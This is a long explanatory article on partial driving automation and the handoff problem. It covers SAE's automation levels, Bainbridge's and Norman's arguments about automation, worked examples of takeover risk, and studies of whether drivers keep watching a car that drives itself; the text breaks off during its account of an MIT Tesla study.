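# Partial driving automation and the handoff problem: why giving drivers only the hardest moments can be dangerous

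## Which part of the driving does the car do, and which part is left to the person?

Partial driving automation systems steer, brake and accelerate a car by themselves while a human driver watches the road and steps in where the system falls short. They are now common. China's industry ministry put their penetration in passenger vehicles at 70.5 percent in July 2026, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. A Reuters article carried by TimesLIVE reported in February 2026 that almost all assisted-driving systems on the market were of this type.

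More capable systems let the driver look away for a while, and a few need no driver. Most still rely at some point on a handoff, in which the automation passes control to a person. The handoff problem is the worry that people take over badly, partly because they have had so little else to do.

### One motorway drive at three levels

Suppose a woman drives 80 kilometres of motorway at a steady 90 km/h, which is 25 metres a second. She joins from a slip road and switches the automation on. For half an hour nothing happens. Then a crash ahead blocks her lane. Later a front tyre bursts, and she fits the spare and continues to her exit. The engineering body SAE International defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5, and what she has to do in each of these events depends on the level.

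At Level 2, the car keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead during a quiet half hour of driving. The driver is not steering, but she has to watch the road as if she were, because the system can recognise only some of what may appear on it. If a lane is blocked, the car may or may not brake, and it may not warn her, so she has to notice the flashing lights, brake and steer round the obstruction. If a tyre fails, she has to bring the car under control. She also takes the wheel at her exit, because she knows which exit she needs.

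At Level 3 she can read for the half hour while the car steers, watches the traffic and responds to it. When the car detects that it can't handle the crash scene, it sounds an alarm and keeps driving for some seconds while she puts the book down, works out what is in front of her and takes over. The alarm may never sound for the tyre, but SAE expects her to feel the car pull to one side and act anyway. The car alerts her again before the exit.

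At Level 4 she can sleep. The car finds a way past the crash or stops by itself, and after the tyre bursts it moves out of the traffic and stops. Near the exit it alerts her that she should drive the rest of the way. If she stays asleep, the car stops safely. She has not reached home, but she was not required to respond to the alert.

### How SAE draws the lines

The numbered levels of driving automation come from J3016, a standard SAE International first issued in 2014. Its 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, divides driving into steering, controlling speed, detecting and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. It doesn't count choosing the destination and route as part of this work. It treats the fallback, which is whatever somebody has to do when the system fails or leaves the conditions it can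 handle, as a separate job. The levels differ in which of these jobs the car does and which the person does.

| Level and SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
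| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | Person in the driver's seat, who becomes the driver | Limited |
| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Under SAE's definitions, a Level 2 system both steers and controls speed, while the driver is expected to supervise it and complete the work of detecting and responding to objects and events. A Level 3 system does all of the driving, but a "fallback-ready user" is expected to be receptive to its requests to intervene and to failures elsewhere in the vehicle. A Level 4 system does the driving and also handles the fallback, "without any expectation that a user will need to intervene".

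SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) replaced this edition in September 2026. It has plainer one-line descriptors, though SAE cautions that they are not the definitions. SAE now describes Level 2 as support for steering and speed "with continual driver supervision necessary", and Level 3 as automated driving "with human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". The division of labour in the motorway example stays the same.

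The biggest step in the scheme is from Level 2 to Level 3. SAE International's public chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), tells users of Level 2 features that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, counts anyone who is expected to pay attention as still driving. A system that lets the driver sit with folded arms can therefore still be Level 2.

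An SAE level describes the role that the maker intends for the person, regardless of how well the person fills it. Someone who ignores the road at Level 2 is still the driver, and someone who has fallen asleep at Level 3 is still classed as the fallback-ready user, despite being unable to take over. The maker assigns the level, and SAE International concedes that no complete set of tests could establish it from outside. A Level 2 label therefore assumes that the driver will pay attention. The standard doesn't try to establish whether drivers do, which has to be tested by experiment.

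The level also belongs to whichever feature is running at the moment, and the same car may pass through several levels in one trip.

The operating domain in the table's last column (SAE writes "operational design domain") is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to drive, such as types of road, speeds, weather, time of day and visible lane markings. It can be very small. The first Level 3 systems in Germany worked only in good weather, on approved motorways, at up to 60 km/h, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). SAE requires features at Levels 3 and 4 not to start outside their domain and to detect when they are about to leave it. At Level 2, SAE leaves it to the driver to judge whether the system should be on, so the driver has to know the system's limits as well as watch the road.

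### Three kinds of handoff

In a **requested handoff**, the car alerts the driver with a takeover request, which SAE calls a "request to intervene". Whether the request comes early enough depends on two intervals. The time budget runs from the request until the car reaches its limit or the hazard. The takeover time runs from the request until the driver first deliberately steers or brakes.

Some invented numbers for the crash scene show how the two interact. Suppose that the request sounds 200 metres before the blocked lane. At 25 metres a second the time budget is 8 seconds. If the woman's takeover time is 5 seconds, the car has covered 125 metres before she does anything, and 75 metres remain. Hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, stops the car in about 39 metres. Gentle braking, at 3, needs about 104 metres, and she hits the wreck. A takeover time shorter than the time budget is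 therefore not enough, because the budget also has to cover the manoeuvre that follows. (A car that slows down after the request stretches the budget, and SAE describes a Level 3 system doing this after a radar fault.)

SAE doesn't specify how many seconds' notice the car must give. A Level 3 system must keep driving for "at least several seconds" after asking the person to take over, and the request must leave them sufficient time to respond appropriately, which comes close to assuming the problem is already solved. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who works on automated driving, told Reuters in the TimesLIVE article that the car would have to manage a "minimum 6 seconds, probably much more". At the speed in the example, the car travels 150 metres in six seconds. It must detect the difficulty from at least that far away, then keep driving competently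 towards something it has already classed as too difficult.

If nobody responds, the car may carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is an action it takes by itself to reduce the danger, such as slowing to a stop. A Level 4 system must be able to do this whenever its driving has to end, but for a Level 3 system the ability is optional. A Level 3 car that can pull over may be able to do so only where there is a clear shoulder. As a last resort, some cars stop in their own lane with the hazard lights on, which is safer than driving on without adequate control but leaves the car stationary on a motorway.

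A **sudden handoff** gives the driver no advance notice. The system may switch itself off, as in one of SAE's examples, where a camera fault makes a steering feature display a message and disengage at the same moment. There may also be a silent failure, in which the automation stops working properly without warning and the driver can find out only from what they happen to see or feel.

SAE International defines system failure more narrowly than a driver might expect. Its definition excludes brief lapses of a Level 1 or Level 2 feature that stem from "inherent design limitations". A Level 2 car that steers towards an obstacle it was never able to recognise may therefore not count as having failed.

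In a **driver-initiated handoff**, the driver decides to take over from the car. Many of these handoffs are routine, like taking the wheel before an exit, and some are rescues, like braking because the traffic ahead looks wrong. SAE requires Level 1 and Level 2 systems to release control immediately when the driver wants it.

A sudden handoff can be hard to tell apart from one the driver initiates. If the car fails to respond to a stopped lorry and the driver brakes, a data recorder will show that she took over. How early she saw the lorry determines whether she was anticipating a weakness in the system or reacting to a failure it gave no warning of.

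Level 2 depends on drivers taking over suddenly and on their own initiative because of how the driving is divided between car and person. A system can warn only of limits it detects, and a Level 2 system cannot recognise every event that matters, so drivers cannot count on a warning before each one. SAE reserves the term "request to intervene" for Level 3. Level 2 cars do sound alerts, and some will brake to a halt if the driver shows no sign of supervising, but the driver is expected to act without waiting for an alert. The engineer Phil Koopman writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the key to safety at this level is the human supervisor's ability to intervene effectively when necessary, and adds that this is "easier said than done".

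Level 3 depends on the requested handoff. The user may read a book only because the car can request a handoff in time. The exception is a fault that the user can feel, such as a burst tyre, which they must respond to without a request. SAE compares this to a fire alarm, which a person can respond to without having monitored it. The user need not notice that the glass has dropped out of a door mirror. The analogy works well for a blow-out, but less well for a tyre that slowly loses air while the user is absorbed in a film.

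### What the systems on sale ask of the driver

Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are both Level 2 systems as of December 2026, but they show how widely systems within one level can differ. BlueCruise dates from 2021, and Ford's customers have driven more than a billion miles with it switched on, according to Jalopnik's *Even The Cheapest Ford Fathom Will Have The Hardware For Level 2*. It works hands-free on designated motorways, where it controls speed, steering and lane changes while monitoring the driver's gaze, according to UA.News' *Ford to introduce hands-free system for Fathom next year*. It follows the lane and overtakes slower cars but does not handle interchanges, merges or splits, according to Tim Levin in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*. A BlueCruise driver can therefore anticipate some of the handoffs from road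 signs.

Tesla's system has a far larger operating domain. It aims to drive from the owner's driveway to the destination, including through city streets and junctions, but the driver must still watch the road the whole way. The person is left to handle whatever the system gets wrong, which can happen anywhere on the route.

Other carmakers are taking the same approach. Ford plans a second generation of BlueCruise for 2027 that will drive from on-ramp to off-ramp and later, the company hopes, from door to door. Jeff Perez reports in *Ford's $29,000 Fathom Will Have Hands-Free Driving* that drivers using the system will have to pay attention and remain responsible at all times. Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Rivian, Hyundai and others are preparing rivals to Tesla's system, which Levin calls "Level 2++" in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else*. SAE rejects fractional and qualified levels,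 with good reason in this case, because the plus signs indicate added capabilities in the car but no change in the driver's duties.

Level 3 is much rarer. In April 2026, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot and BMW's Personal Pilot L3 were on sale in very limited numbers, and S&P Global expected both to disappear from that year's revised models. The best-known Level 4 system is the robotaxi service of Waymo, Google's sister company, which has carried passengers without a driver since 2020, according to Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE* (2026). People may still help a Level 4 car remotely, for instance by telling it that an object in its lane is an empty bag, but the car does all the driving. No system had reached Level 5 by the start of 2026.

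Most people who use driving automation use Level 2 systems. These systems are taking on more of each journey, but the driver remains fully responsible for supervising them. On the woman's motorway trip, the car did nearly all of the driving, and she handled only a blocked lane, a burst tyre and an exit. How does it affect safety when a person drives only in the moments the car cannot handle?

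## Why are the moments left to the driver likely to be the hardest?

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote about industrial plants where a computer ran the process in normal conditions and a human operator took over in abnormal ones. Driving researchers still start from her paper because a Level 2 or Level 3 car divides the work in much the same way.

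### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge writes that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate as much as they can and leave the operator the tasks they can't automate. Nobody chose these tasks because a person would do them well or because they fit together. Bainbridge calls them "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and the designers may have given little thought to helping the operator do them.

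Broadly, the operator now has to monitor the automation and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of how the process behaves, and awareness of its current state. Operators who ran the plant by hand got all three from doing the work that automation now does.

Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move an industrial plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. A once-experienced operator who has spent a long time watching a computer run the plant may perform like the novice, and may also struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction.

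Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They learn it mainly by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. Drivers who learned in ordinary cars are like those former manual operators.

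Operators need time to build a picture of what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to act immediately has only minimal information to go on.

These losses matter most when the operator has to take over the plant. Something has probably gone wrong by then, and fixing it may require unusual actions. The operator should be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation has made him less skilled and suddenly very busy. Bainbridge concludes that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

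Monitoring is also difficult. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to something on which very little happens. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

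She saw an exception in systems where alarms sound throughout the day, because their operators get plenty of practice. Operators of the most successful systems rarely have to step in, so they may need the most training. Stephen Casner of NASA and Edwin Hutchins of the University of California, San Diego, later raised the question of training for drivers of partially automated cars, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *New Paper Explores Why We Should Train Drivers Using Cars* (2019).

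### Norman's objection: the automation is too quiet

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, agreed that automation caused these difficulties, but in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) he blamed poor feedback. Automation leaves people "out of the loop", meaning that they neither control the machine nor follow what it is doing. Norman thought people could give up control and still keep track of what the machine was doing.

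His best example is a China Airlines 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power in 1985. The aircraft should have started turning right, which would have alerted the crew, but the autopilot kept correcting for the lost power until it reached its limit. By then the crew had no time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control, and it was badly damaged.

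Norman asks the reader to imagine that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The captain would have flown just as little. But a first officer who had to correct more and more would probably have mentioned it, and the crew would have looked for the reason.

Norman also describes a crash in which automation played no part. In 1979 the captain of a commuter aircraft became incapacitated while landing on Cape Cod. The first officer called out that the approach was too low and got no reply, but the captain rarely replied, so the silence raised no suspicion. Norman takes this as evidence that a silent partner of any kind can leave the other person out of the loop.

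Norman argued that the automation of the time had an awkward, intermediate level of intelligence. It could take over routine work, but it could not deal with every abnormality or comment on what it was doing as a colleague would. Designers tended to leave out the commentary because the equipment worked well without it. Norman wanted automation to become either less intelligent or more intelligent.

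Better feedback would help with some failures. A car steering against the pull of a slowly deflating tyre could report that it is correcting more than usual. Feedback would help much less with a stopped lorry that the car's sensors have failed to recognise, because the car has detected nothing unusual to report. It also does little to address Bainbridge's point about practice.

People can also fail to notice feedback. Norman describes a flight in which the autopilot masked the uneven weight caused by a fuel leak, turning the control wheel as it did so. When Norman took part in an informal re-run in a simulator, the second officer missed the turned wheel despite having read the incident report. Norman admitted that designers didn't yet know how to keep people informed without nagging them.

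### Cars leave less time

Casner, Hutchins and Norman applied these arguments to driving in *The challenges of partially automated driving* (2016). In a summary of the paper, Norman (2016) writes that partial automation gives drivers a false sense of security, and that people are especially bad at staying vigilant when their help isn't needed. On the road, it isn't needed nearly all the time. In 2014 the United States had roughly one death for every 100 million miles driven, but Americans drove almost 3 trillion miles, so more than 33,000 people died.

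A pilot at cruising altitude is several miles above the ground and can take minutes to work out a fault. Norman estimates that a driver needs 10 seconds or more to notice that something is wrong and understand it, and a car at 60 mph covers about 270 metres in that time. In *The Human Side of Automation* (2014), Norman also points out that many pilots train in simulators every six months, whereas drivers seldom train again after passing their test.

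Bainbridge did not think a person could be the safeguard against failures that develop within a few seconds and without any earlier sign. She wrote that such a process needs a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025), a review of research on people and automation, cites a study that similarly suggests automation might be better at handling time-critical failures and people at handling most others.

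Some handoffs in a car may still work, because many road hazards give earlier signs, though these help only a driver who was watching. For example, brake lights come on and traffic bunches up well before the blocked lane.

### A thousand hazards

How much worse does a driver have to become before automation does net harm? Here is an invented example. A woman meets 1,000 hazards over some period of driving. Of these, 990 are easy, and when alert she fails at 1 in 10,000 of them. The other 10 are hard, and she fails at 1 in 100. If she drives by hand, the expected number of failures is

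990 × 0.0001 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.099 + 0.1 = 0.199,

or about 0.2. The easy hazards account for half of this because there are so many of them.

Suppose her car now handles every easy hazard perfectly and hands over the 10 hard ones. If she deals with these as well as before, the expected number of failures falls by half, to 0.1. Her failure rate rises from 0.02 percent to 1 percent of the hazards she faces, but only because she no longer faces the easy ones. Leaving her only the hard moments therefore does harm only if she gets worse at handling them.

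Suppose the driver does get worse, for Bainbridge's reasons, and now fails at 1 in 20 of the hazards left to her. The expected number of failures is then 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, two and a half times the figure for driving by hand, even though the car made no mistakes with the hazards it handled.

To find the break-even point, call her new failure rate *q* and set the two totals equal:

10 × *q* = 0.199, so *q* = 0.0199, or about 2 percent.

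The automation makes her safer only if she fails at fewer than 1 in 50 handoffs, or 2 percent. She would have failed at 1 percent of these hard hazards driving by hand. The other 1 percent equals the failures the car prevents on easy hazards, averaged over the ten handoffs. So her failure rate on hard hazards can about double before the benefit is gone.

That margin depends heavily on how well people handle easy hazards without automation. If the driver is often tired or looking at her phone, and fails at 1 easy hazard in 1,000, driving by hand produces 1.09 failures and the break-even rate rises to about 11 percent. The automated car, with 0.5 failures, is then much safer. Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, acknowledge a similar argument for adopting imperfect driving automation early, since it will cause some accidents but fewer than distracted people do. They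 add that such estimates may not account for how automation makes people worse at driving.

### Hard for a machine, easy for a person

Bainbridge's argument shows that people are left with the tasks designers couldn't automate. But designers may be unable to automate a task that almost any adult finds easy, so her argument doesn't establish the assumption in the example that the hazards the car hands over are also hard for people.

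In a 2014 talk, Norman described people as especially good at recognising patterns and dealing with the unexpected, but bad at precise, repetitive work and long periods of monitoring. Machines are good at the kinds of work people do badly. For example, a car's stability control can catch a skid faster than its driver could. Young and Stanton accept that automating tasks like this, which are beyond human ability, may cause no trouble. But a car may be unable to interpret a police officer's signal to drive on the wrong side of the road, which a person would follow with little difficulty.

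Tests of Level 2 systems suggest that much of what they leave to the driver is quite ordinary. The American motoring association AAA evaluated five cars in heavy traffic, and according to *Active Driving Assistance* (2025), something notable went wrong about every nine minutes. AAA's fact sheet, *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), breaks the 533 events down:

| What went wrong | Events | Driver intervened |
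|---|---|---|
| Poor response to a vehicle cutting in | 199 | 179 |
| Poor lane centring | 151 | 110 |
| Did not move off again after a stop | 71 | 71 |
| Lane centring or adaptive cruise control switched off | 57 | 55 |
| Braked too little | 43 | 30 |
| Other | 12 | 6 |

Every day, drivers deal with vehicles cutting in and move off when the queue moves. These events were hard for the cars but would be easy for an alert person. But they happened in traffic jams, where speeds are low, so they are weak evidence of what a car hands over at 120 km/h.

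Stationary vehicles are a more dangerous example. In an earlier round of AAA tests, cars collided with disabled vehicles, according to Waymo's *AAA study tests the limits of driver assist systems*. In January 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, hit a fire truck standing on a California highway, though a fire truck is easy for an attentive driver to see. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's inattention and overreliance on the system, along with a design that let him disengage from driving, according to findings quoted in Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020).

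Timing alone can turn an easy hazard into a very hard one. Suppose the woman on the motorway is approaching a stationary car, with the same speed and braking distances as before. If she sees it from 300 metres, she has almost 8 seconds to react and can still stop gently. If she looks up when it is 50 metres away, she has less than half a second to react, even if she then brakes hard.

A handoff can be difficult because of the hazard itself, or because of the driver's state and how much notice she gets. A burst tyre on a wet bend is hard in itself, and some hazards are hard for people and machines alike, as when heavy spray obscures the view of both. Other moments are hard only because the driver was looking elsewhere or was warned late. *DEV* (2025), a proposal for cars that adjust their level of automation to the risk, makes a related distinction between the driver, the environment and the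 vehicle as influences on risk.

In this second situation, suppose the car handles all 10 of the hard hazards and 980 of the easy ones from the same thousand, leaving the driver 10 easy ones, such as stopped cars. Driving by hand still produces 0.199 failures, so the break-even rate is still about 2 percent. But a driver who is watching fails at only 1 in 10,000 of the hazards left to her, so the expected number of failures is 0.001, about 1/200 of the number when driving by hand.

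Now suppose that she is looking away at one handoff in ten, and that when she is looking away she fails half the time. Almost all of the failures come from that one handoff:

9 × 0.0001 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5009.

This is almost the same as the earlier 0.5, and she has lost no skill. If she were looking away at about 1 in 25 handoffs, she would break even.

The two versions give the same total but call for different remedies. If the hazards are hard in themselves, a driver restored to full attention and skill still has 0.1 failures. If they are easy, attention and enough notice remove nearly all of the danger. Real systems presumably leave drivers a mixture of both, and AAA's results suggest that the hazards in slow traffic are mostly easy. If so, the moments left to the driver are hard more often because of the driver's situation than because of the hazard itself.

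### Fewer handoffs, each of them worse

Better automation should reduce the number of handoffs, but it may also make each remaining one more dangerous. Human-factors researcher Mica Endsley calls this the automation conundrum. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016) reports her view that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely the people overseeing it are to know what they need to know and be able to take over. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, makes the same point about drivers' attention in IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road*.

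Part of the reason is that a driver who hasn't needed to act for a month reasonably expects that she won't need to today, so she watches and practises less. The hazards may also change. If engineers fix the simplest remaining problems first, those left after each update will tend to be stranger than the ones already fixed.

Total risk falls when the number of handoffs shrinks by a larger factor than the driver's failure rate grows. If the car hands over *N* hazards and the driver fails to handle a proportion *q* of them, the expected number of failures is *N* × *q*, assuming the car makes no mistakes with the rest. An update that halves *N* therefore reduces the total only if *q* less than doubles.

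These figures, also invented, follow one car through a series of improvements:

| Hazards handed over, per 1,000 | Driver's failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (driving by hand) | 0.02% | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.11% | 0.11 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.10 |

At 100 handoffs, the driver has enough to do to stay as alert as she would driving by hand, and she benefits from the car's help. Cutting the handoffs to 10 is much more dangerous, because her failure rate rises about 46-fold while the number of handoffs falls only 10-fold. The next improvement lowers the risk from 0.50 to 0.30, but she would still be safer with no automation. A carmaker could therefore truthfully show that each new version was safer than the last while selling a car more dangerous than an ordinary one driven by an alert person.

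Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, make a similar argument about the people who supervise self-driving test cars. They conclude that a supervisor's job gets harder as the technology matures, and suggest that the same kind of analysis could apply to highly capable production cars.

AAA's tests suggest how much *N* varies between systems on sale. AAA (2025) found a notable event every 2.3 miles with systems that require hands on the wheel, and every 7.2 miles with hands-free ones. If the events were equally serious, drivers of the hands-free cars could fail at each one about three times as often before those cars lost their advantage. AAA was evaluating the cars, so its tests don't show how often ordinary owners would fail.

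Counting failures also leaves out how much harm each one does. Norman predicted in his talk that automation would reduce the number of accidents, but that the remaining ones would tend to be large, involving many vehicles. If so, the number of handoffs has to fall enough to offset the greater harm from each failure as well.

The driver's failure rate can't exceed 100 percent, so the expected number of failures can't exceed the number of handoffs. If the car hands over few enough hazards, it is therefore safer than an alert person driving by hand, even if its driver is asleep every time. In the example, this happens once the car hands over fewer than about 1 hazard in 5,000.

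## Do people keep watching a car that drives well?

The driver of a Level 2 car can step in only if she notices that she needs to. In the invented example of easy hazards, looking away at about 1 handoff in 25 would cancel the whole benefit of the automation. Researchers have filmed real drivers on commutes, on test tracks and in month-long trials to see how well they keep watch, and the results conflict.

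### Why monitoring is hard

In 1948 the British psychologist N. H. Mackworth published an experiment modelled on the work of wartime radar operators. People watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps, one a second. About 12 times each half hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key when they saw it. They missed roughly one in six of these jumps during the first half hour and about one in four during the second, and did no better for the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

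Mackworth's watchers were trying to pay attention and had nothing else to do. They also had something to respond to more often than many drivers of automated cars do. A double jump came every two and a half minutes on average, whereas AAA's test cars in heavy traffic did something notable about every nine minutes. But a road offers more to look at than a blank dial, and a stopped lorry is easier to see than a slightly long jump, so Mackworth's miss rates can't be applied directly to driving.

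Letting drivers take breaks while the car drives may not keep them alert. A review published by NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, describes a simulator experiment by Neubauer and colleagues (2011) with a monotonous 35-minute drive. Some drivers could choose when to hand control to the car, for five minutes at a time. At the end they had to handle an emergency by hand, which tested whether the breaks had left them fresher. Automation that drivers chose for themselves seemed to threaten their alertness as much as automation imposed on them.

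An overreliant driver trusts the automation to do more than it can, so she doesn't monitor it. This differs from fading attention because she is able to watch the road but sees little reason to. A month without trouble is poor evidence of how the car will perform in a new situation.

Some drivers also misunderstand what the car will do. In 2018 Ford asked more than 40 people to drive a Cadillac with General Motors' hands-free system, Super Cruise, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*. One in four wrongly believed that the car would steer itself back if it veered out of its lane, and 80 percent missed the first flashing light signaling them to take over, though they noticed later warnings. When Ford tested its own unfinished system in 2019, 60 percent of drivers made the same mistake about steering. Ford told the newspaper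 that it improved the displays and messages before launch, and that nearly everyone in pre-launch tests understood the critical features after one drive. General Motors said the 2018 results do not reflect its current system.

Drivers then give other tasks the attention that driving no longer seems to need. In a simulator study by Carsten and colleagues (2012), drivers did more unrelated tasks as the car took over more of the driving. They also did more of these tasks when the car controlled only the steering than when it controlled only the speed. This makes sense because steering needs constant small corrections, so a driver who is steering can't look away for long.

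### More automation, worse recoveries

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that as the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people knew less about what was going on and did worse when the automation failed and they had to take over. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, a more recent experimental paper, calls this the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

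The meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The degree counted as higher if the machine did more of the work at a given stage or took on a later stage. The stages were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Because the experiments measured very different things, the researchers ranked the conditions within each one by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 if performance always rises with automation and −1 if it always falls.

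| What the experiments measured | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | −0.24 |

Situation awareness means knowing what is around the vehicle or process, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

The individual results were more mixed than the averages. Nine experiments measured performance after a breakdown. In five of them, people did worse with more automation, in three it made almost no difference, and in one they did better.

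The most dramatic figure came from six experiments that covered the step from automation that helps people understand a situation to automation that chooses the action for them. The correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of the six experiments measured that performance, so the figure is based on very little data.

A Level 2 car is well past that line, because it chooses and carries out its own steering and braking. The meta-analysis is therefore a reason to expect trouble on the road, but it doesn't measure that trouble. Its experiments came from aviation, process control and similar work, most participants were students, and rankings can't show how much worse anyone got.

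### Drivers who looked away

In an early trial in the autumn of 2012, Google let several employees use self-driving Lexuses for the motorway part of their commute, as Hod Lipson and Melba Kurman describe in Nautilus' *Your Robot Car Should Ignore You*. The employees drove to the motorway, merged, settled into a lane and switched the system on. Google had warned them that the technology was at an early stage and that they should pay attention all the time. A camera filmed them for the whole journey.

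The people in Google's trial loved the cars, but on the videos engineers saw one man turn around to search the back seat for a phone charger, and others relax. In an October 2015 report, Google wrote that "people trust technology very quickly once they see it works", and gave the trial as a reason for aiming only at cars that need no driver.

The trial is limited evidence. In its account, Google did not report how many employees looked away or for how long, or compare them with the same people driving by hand, who may also have looked for chargers. Google was also using the trial to explain a business decision. Still, the trial shows that a clear warning and a visible camera did not keep everyone's eyes on the road.

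*Human Factors Issues Associated with Limited Ability Autonomous Driving Systems* (2013), a Virginia Tech study, compared adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance, with cruise control combined with automatic steering. According to Nautilus, 12 people aged 25 to 34 drove on a test track for about three hours. With the steering automated, seven of them (58 percent) watched a DVD at some point and three (25 percent) read. The drivers looked away from the road about 33 percent of the time.

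They also took an estimated 3,325 glances of more than two seconds away from the road, about 277 per driver, or roughly one every 40 seconds. These long glances took up 8 percent of the time, so the average one would have lasted about three seconds. At 90 km/h, a car covers 75 metres in that time.

The experimenters had made distraction very easy, however. They asked the drivers to imagine a long trip, encouraged them to bring their phones, and supplied food, reading material and films. A researcher sat beside each driver and watched a DVD, supposedly for homework. On a closed track, with nobody objecting, people may have felt that looking away was safe or even expected. So the figures show what some drivers will do when given every opportunity, but are a poor guide to how often drivers do the same on public roads. The drivers also differed greatly, and some resisted the temptations altogether.

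The comparison between the two systems is stronger because drivers faced the same temptations with both. Drivers doing another task divided their attention differently when the car also steered. The researchers limited their conclusion to a reliable system that "does not monitor or otherwise restrict behavior", and most cars now on sale do monitor the driver in some way.

### Drivers who looked but did not act

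In 2018 Victor, Tivesten and colleagues showed in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* that keeping the driver's eyes on the road may not be enough. They recruited 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving, and put each of them in a specially programmed Volvo on a Swedish test track. The car followed another at up to 70 km/h and drove almost perfectly for half an hour. Then the car in front swerved to reveal either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane, about three seconds ahead.

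The Volvo braked by itself for 30 of the drivers. For the other 76 it did nothing, and 21 of them (28 percent) hit the obstacle while looking at it. All the drivers had instructions to supervise the car and knew they could steer or brake at any time. Some had attended a class about a week earlier on the car's limitations and the risky situations to watch for. Others got reminders whenever they stopped paying attention, or had to keep their hands on the wheel. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but people still crashed.

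The drivers who crashed tended to respond later at every stage, from showing surprise to braking. Some never put their hands on the wheel, and all of them had reported high trust in the car. Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers have to understand that they need to act, and that seeing the obstacle doesn't guarantee that understanding.

The experiments had no group driving by hand, so we don't know how many of these people would have crashed without the automation. At 70 km/h, the car covers about 58 metres in three seconds, and hard braking takes up about 24 of them, so a driver who only braked had to start within about 1.8 seconds. Some alert drivers would probably also brake too late. But the obstacle had been briefly visible on a bend 14 seconds earlier, and slow reflexes don't explain why someone would watch a collision coming without reaching for the wheel.

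*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, compared the two. When drivers were supervising the car rather than driving it, they made their first relevant manoeuvre later and had a shorter time to collision (the gap to the hazard divided by the closing speed). But the automation had no consistent effect on when they first looked at the hazard. Most people driving by hand acted before they had to, while those supervising were more inclined to wait and react.

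This matters for the example of the thousand hazards, where a watching driver failed at only 1 easy hazard in 10,000. That failure rate may be right for someone who is driving, but it looks much too low for someone who sees a stopped car and expects the automation to deal with it.

### Drivers who kept watching

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Lex Fridman and colleagues (2019) put cameras in volunteers' own Teslas and recorded months of ordinary driving. These owners drove more than 100,000 miles with Autopilot on, about a third of their total. The researchers reviewed nearly 19,000 times when Autopilot was switched off and looked closely at those where the driver had stepped in because of some difficulty.

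They concluded that the drivers had remained "functionally vigilant". This is a different test from the one at Virginia Tech. A functionally vigilant driver may glance at her phone, provided she notices when she is needed and takes over in time. This is arguably the better test, because safety depends on the takeover rather than the glances. The drivers were also in their own cars, on roads they knew, and faced real consequences if they made a mistake.

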